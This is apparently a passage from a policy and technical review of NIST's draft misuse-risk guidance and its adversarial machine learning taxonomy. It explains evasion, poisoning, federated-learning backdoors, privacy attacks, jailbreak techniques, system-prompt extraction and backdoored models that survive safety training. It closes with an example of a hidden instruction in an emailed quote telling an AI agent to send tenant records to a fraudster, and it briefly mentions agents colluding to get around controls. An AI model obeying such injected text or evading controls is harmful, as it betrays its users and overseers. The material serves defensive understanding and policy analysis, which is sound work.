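In its first draft, NIST wrote that companies further down the supply chain had important roles but "are not the focus of this document". The AI Alliance replied that a model's original developer cannot foresee every use. For example, a model that summarises text might summarise a restaurant's lunch options or potential threats from a terrorist organisation. The technical task is the same, but the risk is very different. Other companies choose the model, adapt it, add safeguards and monitor the result. The AI Alliance therefore asked NIST either to cover all of these companies or to limit the developer's duties to the risks it is best placed to reduce, so that developers would not have to supervise their customers' businesses.

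The argument for focusing on the first developer is that only it can filter the original training data or test the model before anyone else has it. Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024) of GovAI agreed with this focus but wanted developers to do more about the rest of the chain, for instance by opening two-way channels for incident reports with companies that build on their models and choosing cloud providers that check who their customers are.

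NIST largely accepted the request for wider coverage by adding the eight supply-chain roles. CDT (2025), commenting alone in the second round, called the new recommendations clear and actionable. The recommendations are still much less detailed than the guidance for developers, because each role gets only a short paragraph, with no list of records that would show whether a company had followed them.

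NIST did not adopt a related request from CDT and Data & Society that developers warn customers how fragile a model's safeguards are. The two groups cited research showing that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data seem harmless. A shop that trains a chatbot on its old customer-service messages might therefore unknowingly make it easier to misuse. In the same sentence in both drafts, NIST tells developers to share the steps that downstream companies should take, but does not mention fragility.

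### Open models and marginal risk

Some of the sharpest criticism concerned open-weight models. A research fellow at the Mercatus Center (2024), writing in a personal capacity, wrote that the first draft treated open-source AI as "an inconvenient afterthought". In *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*, TechFreedom asked NIST to reissue the draft and mark which practices apply to open models and which to closed ones. ICLE, a law and economics centre, thought the whole approach to assessing risk was too restrictive.

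The AI Alliance made the most detailed case. It argued that Objectives 5 and 6 relied on powers to withdraw a model, watch its use and moderate its behaviour, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights, and that Objective 3 treated copying as theft, although open developers invite people to copy their models. It also said that open models have safety benefits, because outsiders can examine them and find weaknesses that closed models share. NTIA, another Commerce agency, had just recommended against restricting the publication of weights for the time being, and had endorsed marginal risk as a way to avoid treating open models more strictly than comparable alternatives. SIIA added that people would come to expect "managed" risk to mean no risk, a standard that no open developer could meet.

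Other commenters liked the provisions that the AI Alliance disliked. Harvard's GETTING-Plurality Research Network singled out Objectives 5 and 6 as particularly strong. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged the benefits of open models but worried that developers lose control of a model once they publish it and can't, for example, keep the weights from terrorists. They recommended that developers assess risks more extensively before publishing a highly capable model, and that they not publish one "more capable than all existing models".

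NIST accepted the request to address marginal risk. In one recommendation in the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute had already told developers to compare a model's help with that of other resources available to an attacker, though it did not use the term. The criticism that NIST had ignored marginal risk was therefore only partly fair. The second draft applies only to the "additional or novel misuse risk" that a model introduces, and the term "marginal risk" now appears in both its scope and its practice on risk assessment.

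On open models, it accepted a good deal by softening its language:

- The first draft told developers to increase access, for instance by releasing weights, "only when misuse risks are adequately managed". The second tells them to base deployment decisions on the available safeguards and how well they work.
- A developer that found the risk too high was originally to consider modifying, delaying or cancelling the release. The second draft mentions only modifying or delaying it.
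- Advice on when publishing weights is appropriate became advice on releasing a model in stages, although the warning that publication is hard to undo remains.
- The second draft suggests a feedback channel for reports of misuse once weights are public, much as the AI Alliance had proposed.

NIST rejected TechFreedom's request to mark which practices apply to open models and the GovAI researchers' proposed rule against publishing the most capable models. The resulting guidance is easier for open developers to accept, but it gives them little help in judging when publication would be too risky.

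Marginal risk can support either side, depending on the model. If a new open model only matches several that people can already download, publishing it adds little risk, as the AI Alliance would argue. But if the model surpasses every other at something dangerous, attackers have no equivalent to use instead, so its marginal risk could be large, which would support the caution of Schuett and colleagues.

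The drafts also differ in how they treat a model's benefits. The first draft told developers directly to weigh a model's potential benefits against its misuse risks when setting thresholds. The main text of the second discusses the costs and benefits of safeguards, but mentions the model's own benefits only as a possible reason to change its developer's risk tolerance. CDT and Data & Society had argued that a model with large benefits may deserve release even if its developer cannot manage every risk. CDT later praised the second draft for more robust guidance on weighing benefits against risks, but the main text does not support that description.

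### Who sets the limit and who checks it

The first draft recommended that a developer "identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable". The developer was to choose its own threshold for each threat profile and record it.

Schuett and colleagues doubted that such numbers should decide releases, because estimates of risk are still unreliable. They proposed relying mainly on capability thresholds, which are test results that a developer decides in advance would be worrying. The developer releases a model that reaches them only with adequate safeguards. In the earlier payments-company example, the $1 million tolerance is a risk threshold, and whether a model stays within it depends on what criminals will do. A capability threshold might require stronger safeguards for any model that completes a practice attack in more than one in ten attempts, which the developer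 can check in a laboratory.

Someone still has to decide that one attempt in ten is the right cutoff, and Schuett and colleagues would use risk thresholds to help make that choice. It still involves guesswork, but the developer makes it before seeing the results or announcing a launch date. For the most capable models, Schuett and colleagues also wanted a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases.

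CDT and Data & Society thought a developer should not set its risk tolerance before learning what the model can do, what safeguards would cost and how large the model's benefits might be. They also expected developers to exaggerate those benefits, so they asked that each developer record every factor it weighed and how it weighed them. The safety frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published by then did not explain this weighing in any detail.

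The second draft replaces the practice on setting thresholds with Practice 2.1, which recommends that developers "map anticipated model capabilities to appropriate risk mitigations" and consider the risk in light of their own tolerances. NIST thus adopted the GovAI researchers' idea of linking capabilities to safeguards, but not the predetermined level at which a safeguard becomes necessary. The draft also recommends that developers record the criteria they use to choose safeguards, which meets part of the request from CDT and Data & Society. None of these commenters had asked NIST to drop thresholds altogether.

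In the second round, the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked for something close to the original practice, in which companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure the risk. A developer could do this and still follow the view that tolerances should respond to evidence, though the two seem to conflict. It could set a limit before testing, revise it when it learns something relevant, and publish the date and reason for each revision. Outsiders could then see whether the developer had changed the limit just after a bad result.

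NIST also weakened the provisions for outside scrutiny. In the first draft, it told developers to rely on red teams of outside experts who were "meaningfully independent". In the second, it made independence one of several factors to consider. It dropped its recommendation to give information about risk management to independent people with the power to disclose deficiencies publicly, and changed the stated purpose of sharing such information from accountability to advancing the science of AI safety.

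CDT asked NIST to put more weight on independent experts, who have less reason than employees to want a reassuring answer. It wanted developers to consult them on threat profiles and test design, include them in red teams, and let independent evaluators examine a model before release. The Center for AI Policy wanted NIST to specify which records developers should share beyond their public reports. SIIA made the best opposing argument, warning that detailed disclosures could guide attackers and expose companies to lawsuits. Confidential review would address the first risk but only part of the second. NIST has not explained why it cut the independent recipients.

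### Agents and incident reports

Several commenters thought the first draft had too little on AI agents. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) warned that misuse could cascade through networks of agents. Scholars writing through CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, observed that a system that can find and exploit software flaws by itself poses very different risks from one that writes about hacking.

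Schuett and colleagues suggested that developers monitor how an agent's actions affect its surroundings, because its written output may look innocent, and that they consider ways for agents to identify themselves to the services they use. If ten agents each ordered a small amount of a chemical from the same supplier, no single agent's output might look suspicious, and the supplier could connect the orders only if it could tell that the agents worked for the same person.

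NIST did not act on this request, as the second draft's main text has no practice devoted to agents. In the second round, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) argued that agents will make legal responsibility less clear, because their decisions feed into later decisions until the outcome has little to do with what the original deployer intended. It also proposed treating the model as a possible insider threat, since a capable agent with authorised access might drift from its task or collude with other agents to get around controls.

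That last proposal falls outside the draft's scope, because no malicious user is involved when an agent departs from its instructions unprompted. The Center for AI Policy suggested a separate document on misalignment and loss of control, which seems better because the remedies differ. According to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), NIST's testing centre separately asked the public in January 2026 for methods of measuring and improving the security of agents.

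The first draft addressed incident reporting more fully than some comments implied. The Center for Data Innovation asked for a way to track misuse after release. The draft already recommended sending verified reports to incident databases, but its practice for submitting reports covered only employees and contractors. NIST extended this practice to the public and added other developers to the recipients of verified reports.

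However, NIST left out most of what commenters wanted to add to the reports. Schuett and colleagues asked for near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The heading in the first draft covered "incidents and hazards", but the one in the second covers only "misuse incidents". The Center for AI Policy then asked NIST to include security incidents. If someone steals a copy of a model's weights but nobody has used it yet, the second draft's reporting practice does not clearly apply, even though other developers would benefit from an early warning.

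The Institute for Security and Technology drafted a Practice 6.6 under which developers would regularly check their mitigations and share the lessons with other companies. It also asked NIST to adopt a lifecycle of seven distinct stages, from data collection to maintenance, instead of one with overlapping stages, so that each safeguard could be assigned to a specific stage. Distinct stages would help a company assign work, though monitoring and planning overlap in practice.

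Both drafts mention users' privacy, but CDT wanted stronger protection during monitoring. It asked NIST to encourage techniques that show staff only anonymised, aggregated prompts. These techniques can reveal a new pattern of misuse without exposing anyone's conversations. Developers would still need to review flagged conversations because they could not identify which account to block from aggregated prompts alone.

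### Scope and narrower requests

CDT and Data & Society objected most strongly to the exclusion of bias, discrimination and hallucination. They argued that people can deliberately use a model to spread prejudice, and that the harms the draft does cover affect some groups more than others. Women and LGBTQ+ people are most often the targets of intimate images made without consent. Automated filters often remove a disproportionate number of images of LGBTQ+ people from training data, so a detector for abusive images might also work poorly for the people who need it most. This is a good reason to test safeguards on different groups, whether or not NIST widens the document's scope.

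NIST kept the exclusion, but the second draft no longer names the three topics and says only that it does not address every important risk. NIST also removed "aid deception and obfuscation" from its opening examples of misuse. CDT accepted the narrow scope in the second round, provided that developers did not take it as permission to ignore other risks.

Commenters also asked NIST to distinguish between models. Abbate and Lekas, who signed SIIA's letter, wrote that treating all models alike could produce blanket recommendations that suit only some. Schuett and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the definition's criteria for size and training method, few if any of which posed serious risks. They wanted the fullest set of practices to apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. NIST added a statement that implementation may vary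 with a developer's size and resources. Those are poor indicators of how dangerous a model is, because a small company can build or modify a hazardous one.

| Narrower request | Made by | Second draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover physical security as well as cybersecurity | Schuett and colleagues | Tells developers to plan for both | Accepted |
| Use qualitative as well as numerical assessments | CDT and Data & Society | Suggests considering both | Accepted |
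| Provide a framework for measuring misuse risk | AI Alliance | Adds an appendix on choosing tests, but no standard method | Partly accepted |
| Align with the Seoul safety commitments and the G7 code of conduct | Schuett and colleagues | Suggests aligning transparency reports with both | Partly accepted |
| Recommend safety cases | Schuett and colleagues | Asks for evidence that planned safeguards are adequate | Partly accepted |
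| Clarify which models are in scope | Schuett and colleagues | Keeps the executive order's definition | Left alone |

### Credit for the changes

NIST listed five main updates: the appendix on evaluation, the two appendices on particular threats, the emphasis on marginal risk, the changes for open models and the material on the supply chain. All five appear in the text. NIST said the comments had strengthened the guidelines but did not attribute any change to a particular commenter.

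Commenters differed in how far they credited their own feedback for NIST's changes. The AI Alliance said that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations", and CDT said that NIST had incorporated several of CDT's themes. The Center for AI Policy was more cautious, noting changes "aligned with" its earlier feedback, such as more detail on timing across a model's lifecycle.

The AI Alliance's statement is accurate if it means that many of its requests appear in the second draft, but that does not show that the AI Alliance caused the changes. SIIA had also asked NIST to address marginal risk and supply-chain roles. TechFreedom had pressed for marginal risk too, and NTIA had endorsed it in a report published the same month as the first draft. NIST might have aligned its guidance with that of NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, even without public comments.

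## The adversarial machine learning taxonomy and attacks on predictive models

NIST AI 100-2 covers attacks on the model itself, such as corrupting its training data or working out whose medical records it learned from, whereas the misuse guidance covers people who use a working model to harm others. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had circulated an earlier draft on the subject as NISTIR 8269. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, and Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson from industry wrote the first final edition of AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024). Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute joined them for the second edition, which NIST released on 24 March 2025.

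In that edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) rewrote the part on generative models and added a numbered index of attacks. NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year, but it did not release the next draft, which focused on AI agents, until November 2026 (NIST, 2026).

### How NIST classifies an attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks along five axes. The first is the type of system, either predictive AI, which classifies things or forecasts numbers, or generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The second is whether the attack happens during training or deployment.

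The third axis is the attacker's goal. An attack on availability stops other people from getting useful service, an attack on integrity makes the model give answers that suit the attacker, and an attack on privacy reveals something about the training data or the model. Attacks on generative models can have a fourth goal, misuse.

The fourth axis is the attacker's capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the inputs to the finished model, its parameters or its source code, or may only be able to query it. NIST also records whether the attacker can choose the labels on the training data. The last axis is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how it works, and a grey-box attacker falls in between.

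A shared vocabulary helps distinguish between attacks that cause the same failure. For example, a company's malware detector could pass a malicious file as safe in at least two ways. Months earlier, the attacker may have uploaded harmless programs containing an odd string of text to a public site where the company collects training data. The company correctly labelled them harmless, and the detector learned to treat the string as a sign of safety, so the attacker put the same string in the malware. Alternatively, the attacker may never have touched the training data and instead kept altering the malware until the detector accepted it.

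| Axis | Planted string | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| System | Predictive | Predictive |
| Stage | Training, then deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Integrity | Integrity |
| Capabilities | Controls some training data and the submitted file, but not the labels | Controls the submitted file and can query the detector |
| Knowledge | Grey-box: knows where the company gets its data | Black-box |
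| Entry in NIST's index | Clean-label backdoor, NISTAML.021 | Black-box evasion, NISTAML.025 |

The detector's log may look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Training the detector on altered malware helps against attackers who work by trial and error, but it doesn't remove the planted string from the training data. If the company reports the incident as NISTAML.021, others that collect files from the same site will know to check their own.

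The index numbers depend on the attacker's goal as well as the technique. Model poisoning has one number when it damages availability, another when it damages integrity and a third when it comes through a supplier. Two analysts who agree on what an attacker did may therefore choose different numbers if they disagree about why the attacker did it. In June 2025 NIST acknowledged an error on the first page of the index, to be corrected in a later revision.

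There is little evidence so far that standards outside NIST have adopted these terms. The OECD's AI Policy Navigator (2026), an international catalogue of AI policies, lists the 2025 edition, but a listing does not show that anyone uses its vocabulary. NIST takes several of its real-world cases from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the non-profit MITRE.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, often so slightly that a person would not notice. Researchers fooled spam filters this way in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently showed how to find such alterations by calculation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the calculation to one step, the fast gradient sign method:

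x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

Here x is the original input, written as a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each number in x increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each rate, as +1 or −1 (or 0 if the rate is zero). ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any one number, and x′ is the altered input. The attacker changes only the input, using the gradient to increase the loss, while training uses gradients to adjust the model and reduce its loss.

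In an invented example, a model takes four numbers as input and estimates the probability that a picture shows a stop sign. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and converts the score to a probability using 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The picture shows a stop sign, and the attacker sets ε to 0.2.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
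| Original value (x) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Gradient (∇L) | −0.58 | 0.29 | −0.87 | 0.58 |
| Sign | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Altered value (x′) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The original score of 0.9 gives a 71% probability that the picture shows a stop sign. The altered score of −0.7 gives 33%, so the model now classifies the picture as not showing one.

A change of 0.2 would be easy to see, but a real image has far more than four numbers. With 10,000 pixels and weights of 0.05 in either direction, changing every pixel by 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary digital image, moves the score by

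10,000 × 0.05 × 1/255 ≈ 1.96.

That is more than the 1.6 drop in the score in the small example. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.02. A model can therefore perform well on images from a noisy camera and still fail when an attacker changes every pixel in the most harmful direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a simple model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits. For this kind of model, the single step is the most damaging change possible within the limit ε. For a neural network, it only approximates that change, because the gradient varies with the input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a stronger attack that takes many small steps, recalculating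 the gradient after each one and keeping the total change within ε.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates altered inputs during training and teaches the model the right answers to them. Mądry and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained model scored 56.1% against the one-step attack and 45.8% against an attack that took 20 smaller steps, so testing only the one-step attack would have overestimated the protection.

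Both figures have improved since then. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compares robust models published up to 2024. The best CIFAR-10 model scores 93.6% on unaltered pictures and 75.28% against a standard set of four attacks with the same limit on changes. However, the robust models in that group were still on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models with the same or a similar design. Adversarial training also takes more computing power, because developers must keep generating new attacks. NIST lists two alternatives, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which can prove that a model resists limited changes but reduce accuracy or require more computation.

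An attacker needs white-box access to calculate the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can estimate it from the model's answers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries, or build a substitute model, develop an attack on it and use that attack against the target. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, altered digits made with a hardened network caused a 40.9% error rate in an ordinary one.

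Real-world attackers often use much simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating gradients. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, some of them by people wearing masks. Gradient attacks are best understood as a way to measure how badly a model can fail, and a company also needs to test its models against the crude tricks attackers are likely to try.

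### Poisoning

A poisoning attack happens during training. NIST distinguishes four kinds:

| Kind | Effect | Mitigations NIST lists | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | The model gets worse at everything | Remove suspicious data; limit the influence of any one sample | Early screening methods need a lot of computation |
| Targeted poisoning | The model gets a few chosen inputs wrong | Control access to data and record its origin; differential privacy | Differential privacy can lower accuracy |
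| Backdoor poisoning | The model errs whenever a trigger appears | Clean the data; reconstruct the trigger; inspect the model | Often fails against subtle triggers; one inspection method needs thousands of extra models |
| Model poisoning | Any of these, by changing the model directly | Reject or shrink suspicious updates; differential privacy | Usually lowers accuracy, and attackers can adapt |

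In an early availability attack, researchers wrote "spam" emails full of words that appear in legitimate messages. A filter trained on these emails learned to block legitimate mail, which would give its users a reason to switch it off. The developer can usually spot such an attack because the model's overall accuracy drops, but only after training the model. Developers can catch the problem earlier by excluding any sample that makes the model less accurate when added. The simplest version of this defense retrains the model for every sample, which is impractical for a million emails.

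Overall accuracy does little to reveal targeted poisoning, because changing the model's answer on one test image in 100,000 moves accuracy by only a thousandth of a percentage point. An attacker who controls the labels can add mislabelled copies of the target to the training data. Without that control, an attacker can add correctly labelled images with small alterations that make the model process them much like the target. The model then gives the target the same label as those images.

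In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger in the training data and later adds it to an input. In 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned other images to that class whenever they carried the patch. Later work used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. Many defences assume that a trigger always looks the same or sits in the same place, so a trigger that changes with each image is harder to find.

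Most research on model poisoning concerns federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones, train copies of a model on their own data and send their changes to a server. The server combines the changes into one shared model. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), which Vassilev and colleagues cite, reports that simply training one client's copy on backdoored data does not work, because the other clients' changes dilute the effect. The attacker can overcome this by multiplying its own change. Suppose the server averages ten clients' changes, the other nine are close to zero, and the attacker wants to raise one of the shared model's weights by 0.3. It submits a change of 3.0:

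(3.0 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 0.3.

The method works best near the end of training. In the 2018 experiments, the shared model performed the backdoor task with high accuracy immediately after one poisoned round.

A change of 3.0 also stands out when the others are near zero. If the server caps every change at 0.5, the attacker can move the weight by only 0.05 in one round, though the cap may also reduce useful changes from honest clients. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes this kind of attack as less realistic in practice and notes that a backdoor from a single client may fade as training continues. The 2018 result shows that one client can plant a backdoor, but not that the backdoor will last.

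Poisoning is hard in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases NIST describes all involved systems that kept learning from outsiders after release. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours of hostile messages from users. Spammers sent Google's Gmail filter millions of emails to try to retrain it, and someone submitted many variants of one ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family. Outsiders can't poison a model in this way if a company trains it once on its own records, although an employee or a supplier could still poison it.

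### Privacy attacks

Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be harmful in itself. For example, if a model was trained on a study of patients with a rare disease, membership reveals a diagnosis. The simplest method works because training reduces a model's loss on the records it sees. If the average loss on training records is 0.20 and the loss on one patient's record is 0.05, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. Some guesses will be wrong, because a typical record may have a low loss even if the model never saw it.

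A method that requires more computation trains thousands of "shadow" models on similar data to learn how a model's answers differ between records it was trained on and records it was not. Vassilev and colleagues report that the two methods have similar precision when the attacker can tolerate few false positives. The method that requires less computation is therefore a sensible first test for a developer, and free software libraries offer membership tests.

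Data reconstruction recovers the records themselves. It began with published statistics. If ten employees earn $60,000 on average and nine of them earn $58,000 on average, the tenth earns

10 × $60,000 − 9 × $58,000 = $78,000.

Researchers have since recovered training samples from neural networks, but one of these attacks assumes that the attacker already knows every training record except the one being recovered, and another requires the model's parameters.

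In property inference, an attacker learns a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients from a certain ethnic group. In model extraction, the attacker learns the model's design or parameters. Extraction is easy for a very simple model. The invented stop-sign model has four weights, and an attacker who knows its form and can see exact probabilities can calculate them all from four well-chosen queries. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that exact extraction is impossible for machine-learning models in general, and that even building an equivalent copy can take a prohibitive amount of computation. Partial extraction can still help an attacker, because knowing more about a model makes evasion easier.

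The main defence for training data is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record can affect the result much. In its basic form, including one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. (This ε is a privacy setting and has nothing to do with the ε in the gradient method.) If a record is equally likely to be in or out of the data, an attacker can guess its membership correctly with a probability of at most

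e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

With ε = 0.5 the limit is 62%, and with ε = 1 it is 73%. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate, so organisations often choose large values. The 2020 US census used ε = 19.61, and e^19.61 is about 330 million, so on this formula the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The actual protection may be much better, because the formula describes the worst case. NIST recommends checking by experiment, for instance by planting artificial records in the training data and testing whether an attacker can detect them.

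Differential privacy protects against membership inference and reconstruction but offers no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data rather than the model. It has also failed in tests against property inference, which is unsurprising because hiding one patient does little to hide a proportion calculated from thousands. Developers can try to prevent extraction by limiting the number of queries or looking for suspicious patterns, but NIST warns that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around both.

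### What the taxonomy leaves to its users

Vassilev and colleagues do not rank these attacks by likelihood or recommend how much risk to accept. They say they deliberately leave aside how organisations should make decisions about AI given the attacks and the limits of the defences. The amount of research on an attack is a poor guide to how likely it is. Researchers have studied gradient methods intensively for more than a decade, yet the people who attacked the phishing detector cropped and blurred their images.

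The axes can still help an organisation narrow its list. Suppose a hospital trained an X-ray classifier once, on its own records, and now lets outside clinics query it. Outsiders cannot easily poison the training data, but they can attempt membership inference, so the hospital should probably test for that first. An email provider that retrains its spam filter every night on users' reports has more reason to start with poisoning and evasion. Both would need other sources, starting with their own incident records, to estimate how likely each attack is and how much damage it would do.

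They would also need to consider threats that don't exploit the way models learn, which NIST therefore excludes from the taxonomy. Stealing a password and copying the hospital's patient database, for example, is ordinary cybercrime, but it would expose far more than an attacker could learn by querying the classifier.

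## Attacks on generative models and AI agents

A classifier that reads X-rays can give a wrong label, but it cannot write malware or send an email. Generative models can do both once a company connects them to the right software, and they take in far more text from strangers. Poisoning, model extraction and several other attacks on predictive models still apply to them. Vassilev and colleagues discuss three classes of attack on generative systems, which differ mainly in the attacker's position:

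| Class | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain attack | Corrupts training data, or publishes a corrupted model for others to build on | Control of some training data or of a model's parameters | Availability, integrity and privacy, plus misuse if a planted trigger disables refusals |
| Direct prompting attack | Uses the system and sends it hostile requests | Ordinary access as a user | Availability, integrity, privacy and misuse |
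| Indirect prompt injection | Writes something the system will read while working for someone else | Control of a web page, email or other document | Availability, integrity and privacy |

Misuse here means getting around restrictions that a system's owner has placed on it, such as safety training. NIST does not divide misuse by subject, because the same techniques often work whether the forbidden topic is explosives or fraud. The index of attacks lists only prompt injection under misuse. The main text also describes fine-tuning circumvention, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals, but the index has no number for this attack. The omission matters for open-weight models because users can retrain them directly.

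### Why models confuse data with instructions

A chatbot's developer writes a system prompt that sets out the model's job and limits. Software combines this prompt with the user's message and any documents the model needs, and the model receives everything as one sequence of text. A sentence from the developer therefore arrives in the same form as a sentence from a stranger's web page, and the model has to use wording and position to determine which one to act on.

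Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form field meant for something like a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so the database never runs the surname as a command. Current language models have no equivalent safeguard. Training can make them more likely to follow the developer's instructions than those on a web page, but it can't guarantee that they will.

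A second channel would not fully solve the problem, because people often want a model to act on what it reads. An employee who tells an assistant to deal with their emails wants it to follow some of the instructions in them. Whether it should pay an invoice or forward a file depends on who is asking and what authority they have, and the email may not show either.

### Supply-chain attacks

Developers of large models collect much of their training data from public websites. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. At five tokens a second without a break, a person would take about 70,000 years to read them all, so no developer can check such a collection by hand.

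Some publishers distribute a data set as a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves. If a listed site's domain name lapses, an attacker can buy it and serve different content to developers who later download the set. The publisher can guard against this by recording a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each page, which the developer compares with the hash of the downloaded page. This check detects changes made after the hash was recorded, but it doesn't detect pages that were malicious from the start, and it also rejects pages with harmless edits, such as spelling corrections.

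Attackers can also poison the later stages of training, in which people write example answers or rate the model's replies. In experiments, a trigger word planted in the training data worked as a universal jailbreak, and other triggers made models summarise text badly. Poisoned coding assistants can suggest insecure code. Such attacks may require poisoning only a small share of the training data.

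Alternatively, an attacker can publish a complete model with a backdoor and wait for companies to adopt it. Researchers have found backdoors that survive when a company trains the model further for its own purposes, and others that survive additional safety training. Scanning the model's files for ordinary software flaws will not reveal a backdoor in the weights. Researchers are trying to find backdoors by studying models' internal workings. Vassilev and colleagues also recommend treating the model as an untrusted component. For example, a company can limit what an undetected backdoor can do by letting the model draft letters but not send them.

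### Direct prompting attacks

The best-known direct attack is the jailbreak, which enables misuse. A hostile user might also try to extract the system prompt, which can be a trade secret, or read confidential records that the system has looked up. If the model operates tools, the user might try to make it run commands on the company's database.

Jailbreaks written by hand exploit two weaknesses of safety training. The first, which NIST calls competing objectives, arises because a model is trained both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. An attacker can make these goals conflict by, for instance, framing a request as role-play. The second, mismatched generalization, arises because a model can process kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover. It may answer a request in a rare language or a simple code that it would refuse in plain English.

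Attackers can also automate the search. If they have a model's weights, they can calculate which extra text makes the model more likely to comply, similar to how the gradient method calculates which pixels to change. Some of this text also works on other models, so an attacker can develop it on an open-weight model and use it against a closed one. Another method needs only ordinary access to three models. The first writes attacks, the second is the target, and the third judges the target's replies so that the first can improve its next attempt.

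Models may also reveal text that their developers meant to keep private. They can memorise passages from their training data, particularly if they are large, and an attacker who knows part of a passage has a better chance of recovering the rest. Researchers have extracted information such as email addresses from certain models at rates above 8%, though the models sometimes attributed it to the wrong person. System prompts can be easier to extract. For some combinations of model and data set, a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of them, so it is unwise for a company to include passwords in its system prompts.

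NIST's mitigations for direct attacks span the life of a system and include safety training, classifiers, monitoring and limits on queries. Many have drawbacks. One technique sends the model several randomly altered copies of each prompt and combines the answers, so five copies require about five times as much computation, and the combined answer may be worse. Removing toxic material from the training data can leave a model less able to recognise such material later.

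### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect attack, the attacker does not need to log in to the system, and the victim is often a legitimate user. Injected text can reduce availability by giving the model a long, pointless task or telling it not to use its search tool. It can damage integrity by making the model misreport a source or recommend a fraudulent product, and it can breach privacy, for instance by making an email assistant forward its user's messages.

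Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model consults a store of documents before answering. Researchers have shown that a single poisoned document in the store can be enough for an attacker to achieve several objectives. The most serious cases involve agents, because an agent can act on an injected instruction as well as repeat it.

Suppose a property manager uses an agent that reads contractors' quotes, looks up tenants' details and sends emails. A fraudster wants the tenants' phone numbers and bank details.

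A fraudster emails a quote for roof repairs that contains a passage, invisible to a human reader, telling any AI system to send tenant records to an outside address. The first mitigation is to filter instructions out of third-party material, but the filter only stops passages it recognises. Attackers can encode the passage or have it direct the model to a second page that contains the real instruction. A strict filter can also remove legitimate instructions from honest quotes, such as a request to reply by Friday.

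When an employee asks the agent to compare the week's quotes, the software combines the system prompt, the request and the quotes into one input. Developers can mark where untrusted text begins and ends and tell the model not to follow any instructions inside it. NIST calls one version of this spotlighting. It makes the source of each passage clearer to the model, but the markings and the warning are also text, and the model may fail to follow them.

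**The model treats the passage as an instruction.** Developers can make this less likely by training the model to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and both over text from a document. They can also use a second model to detect injections. These measures reduce the number of successful attacks, but attackers can fool the detector too, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

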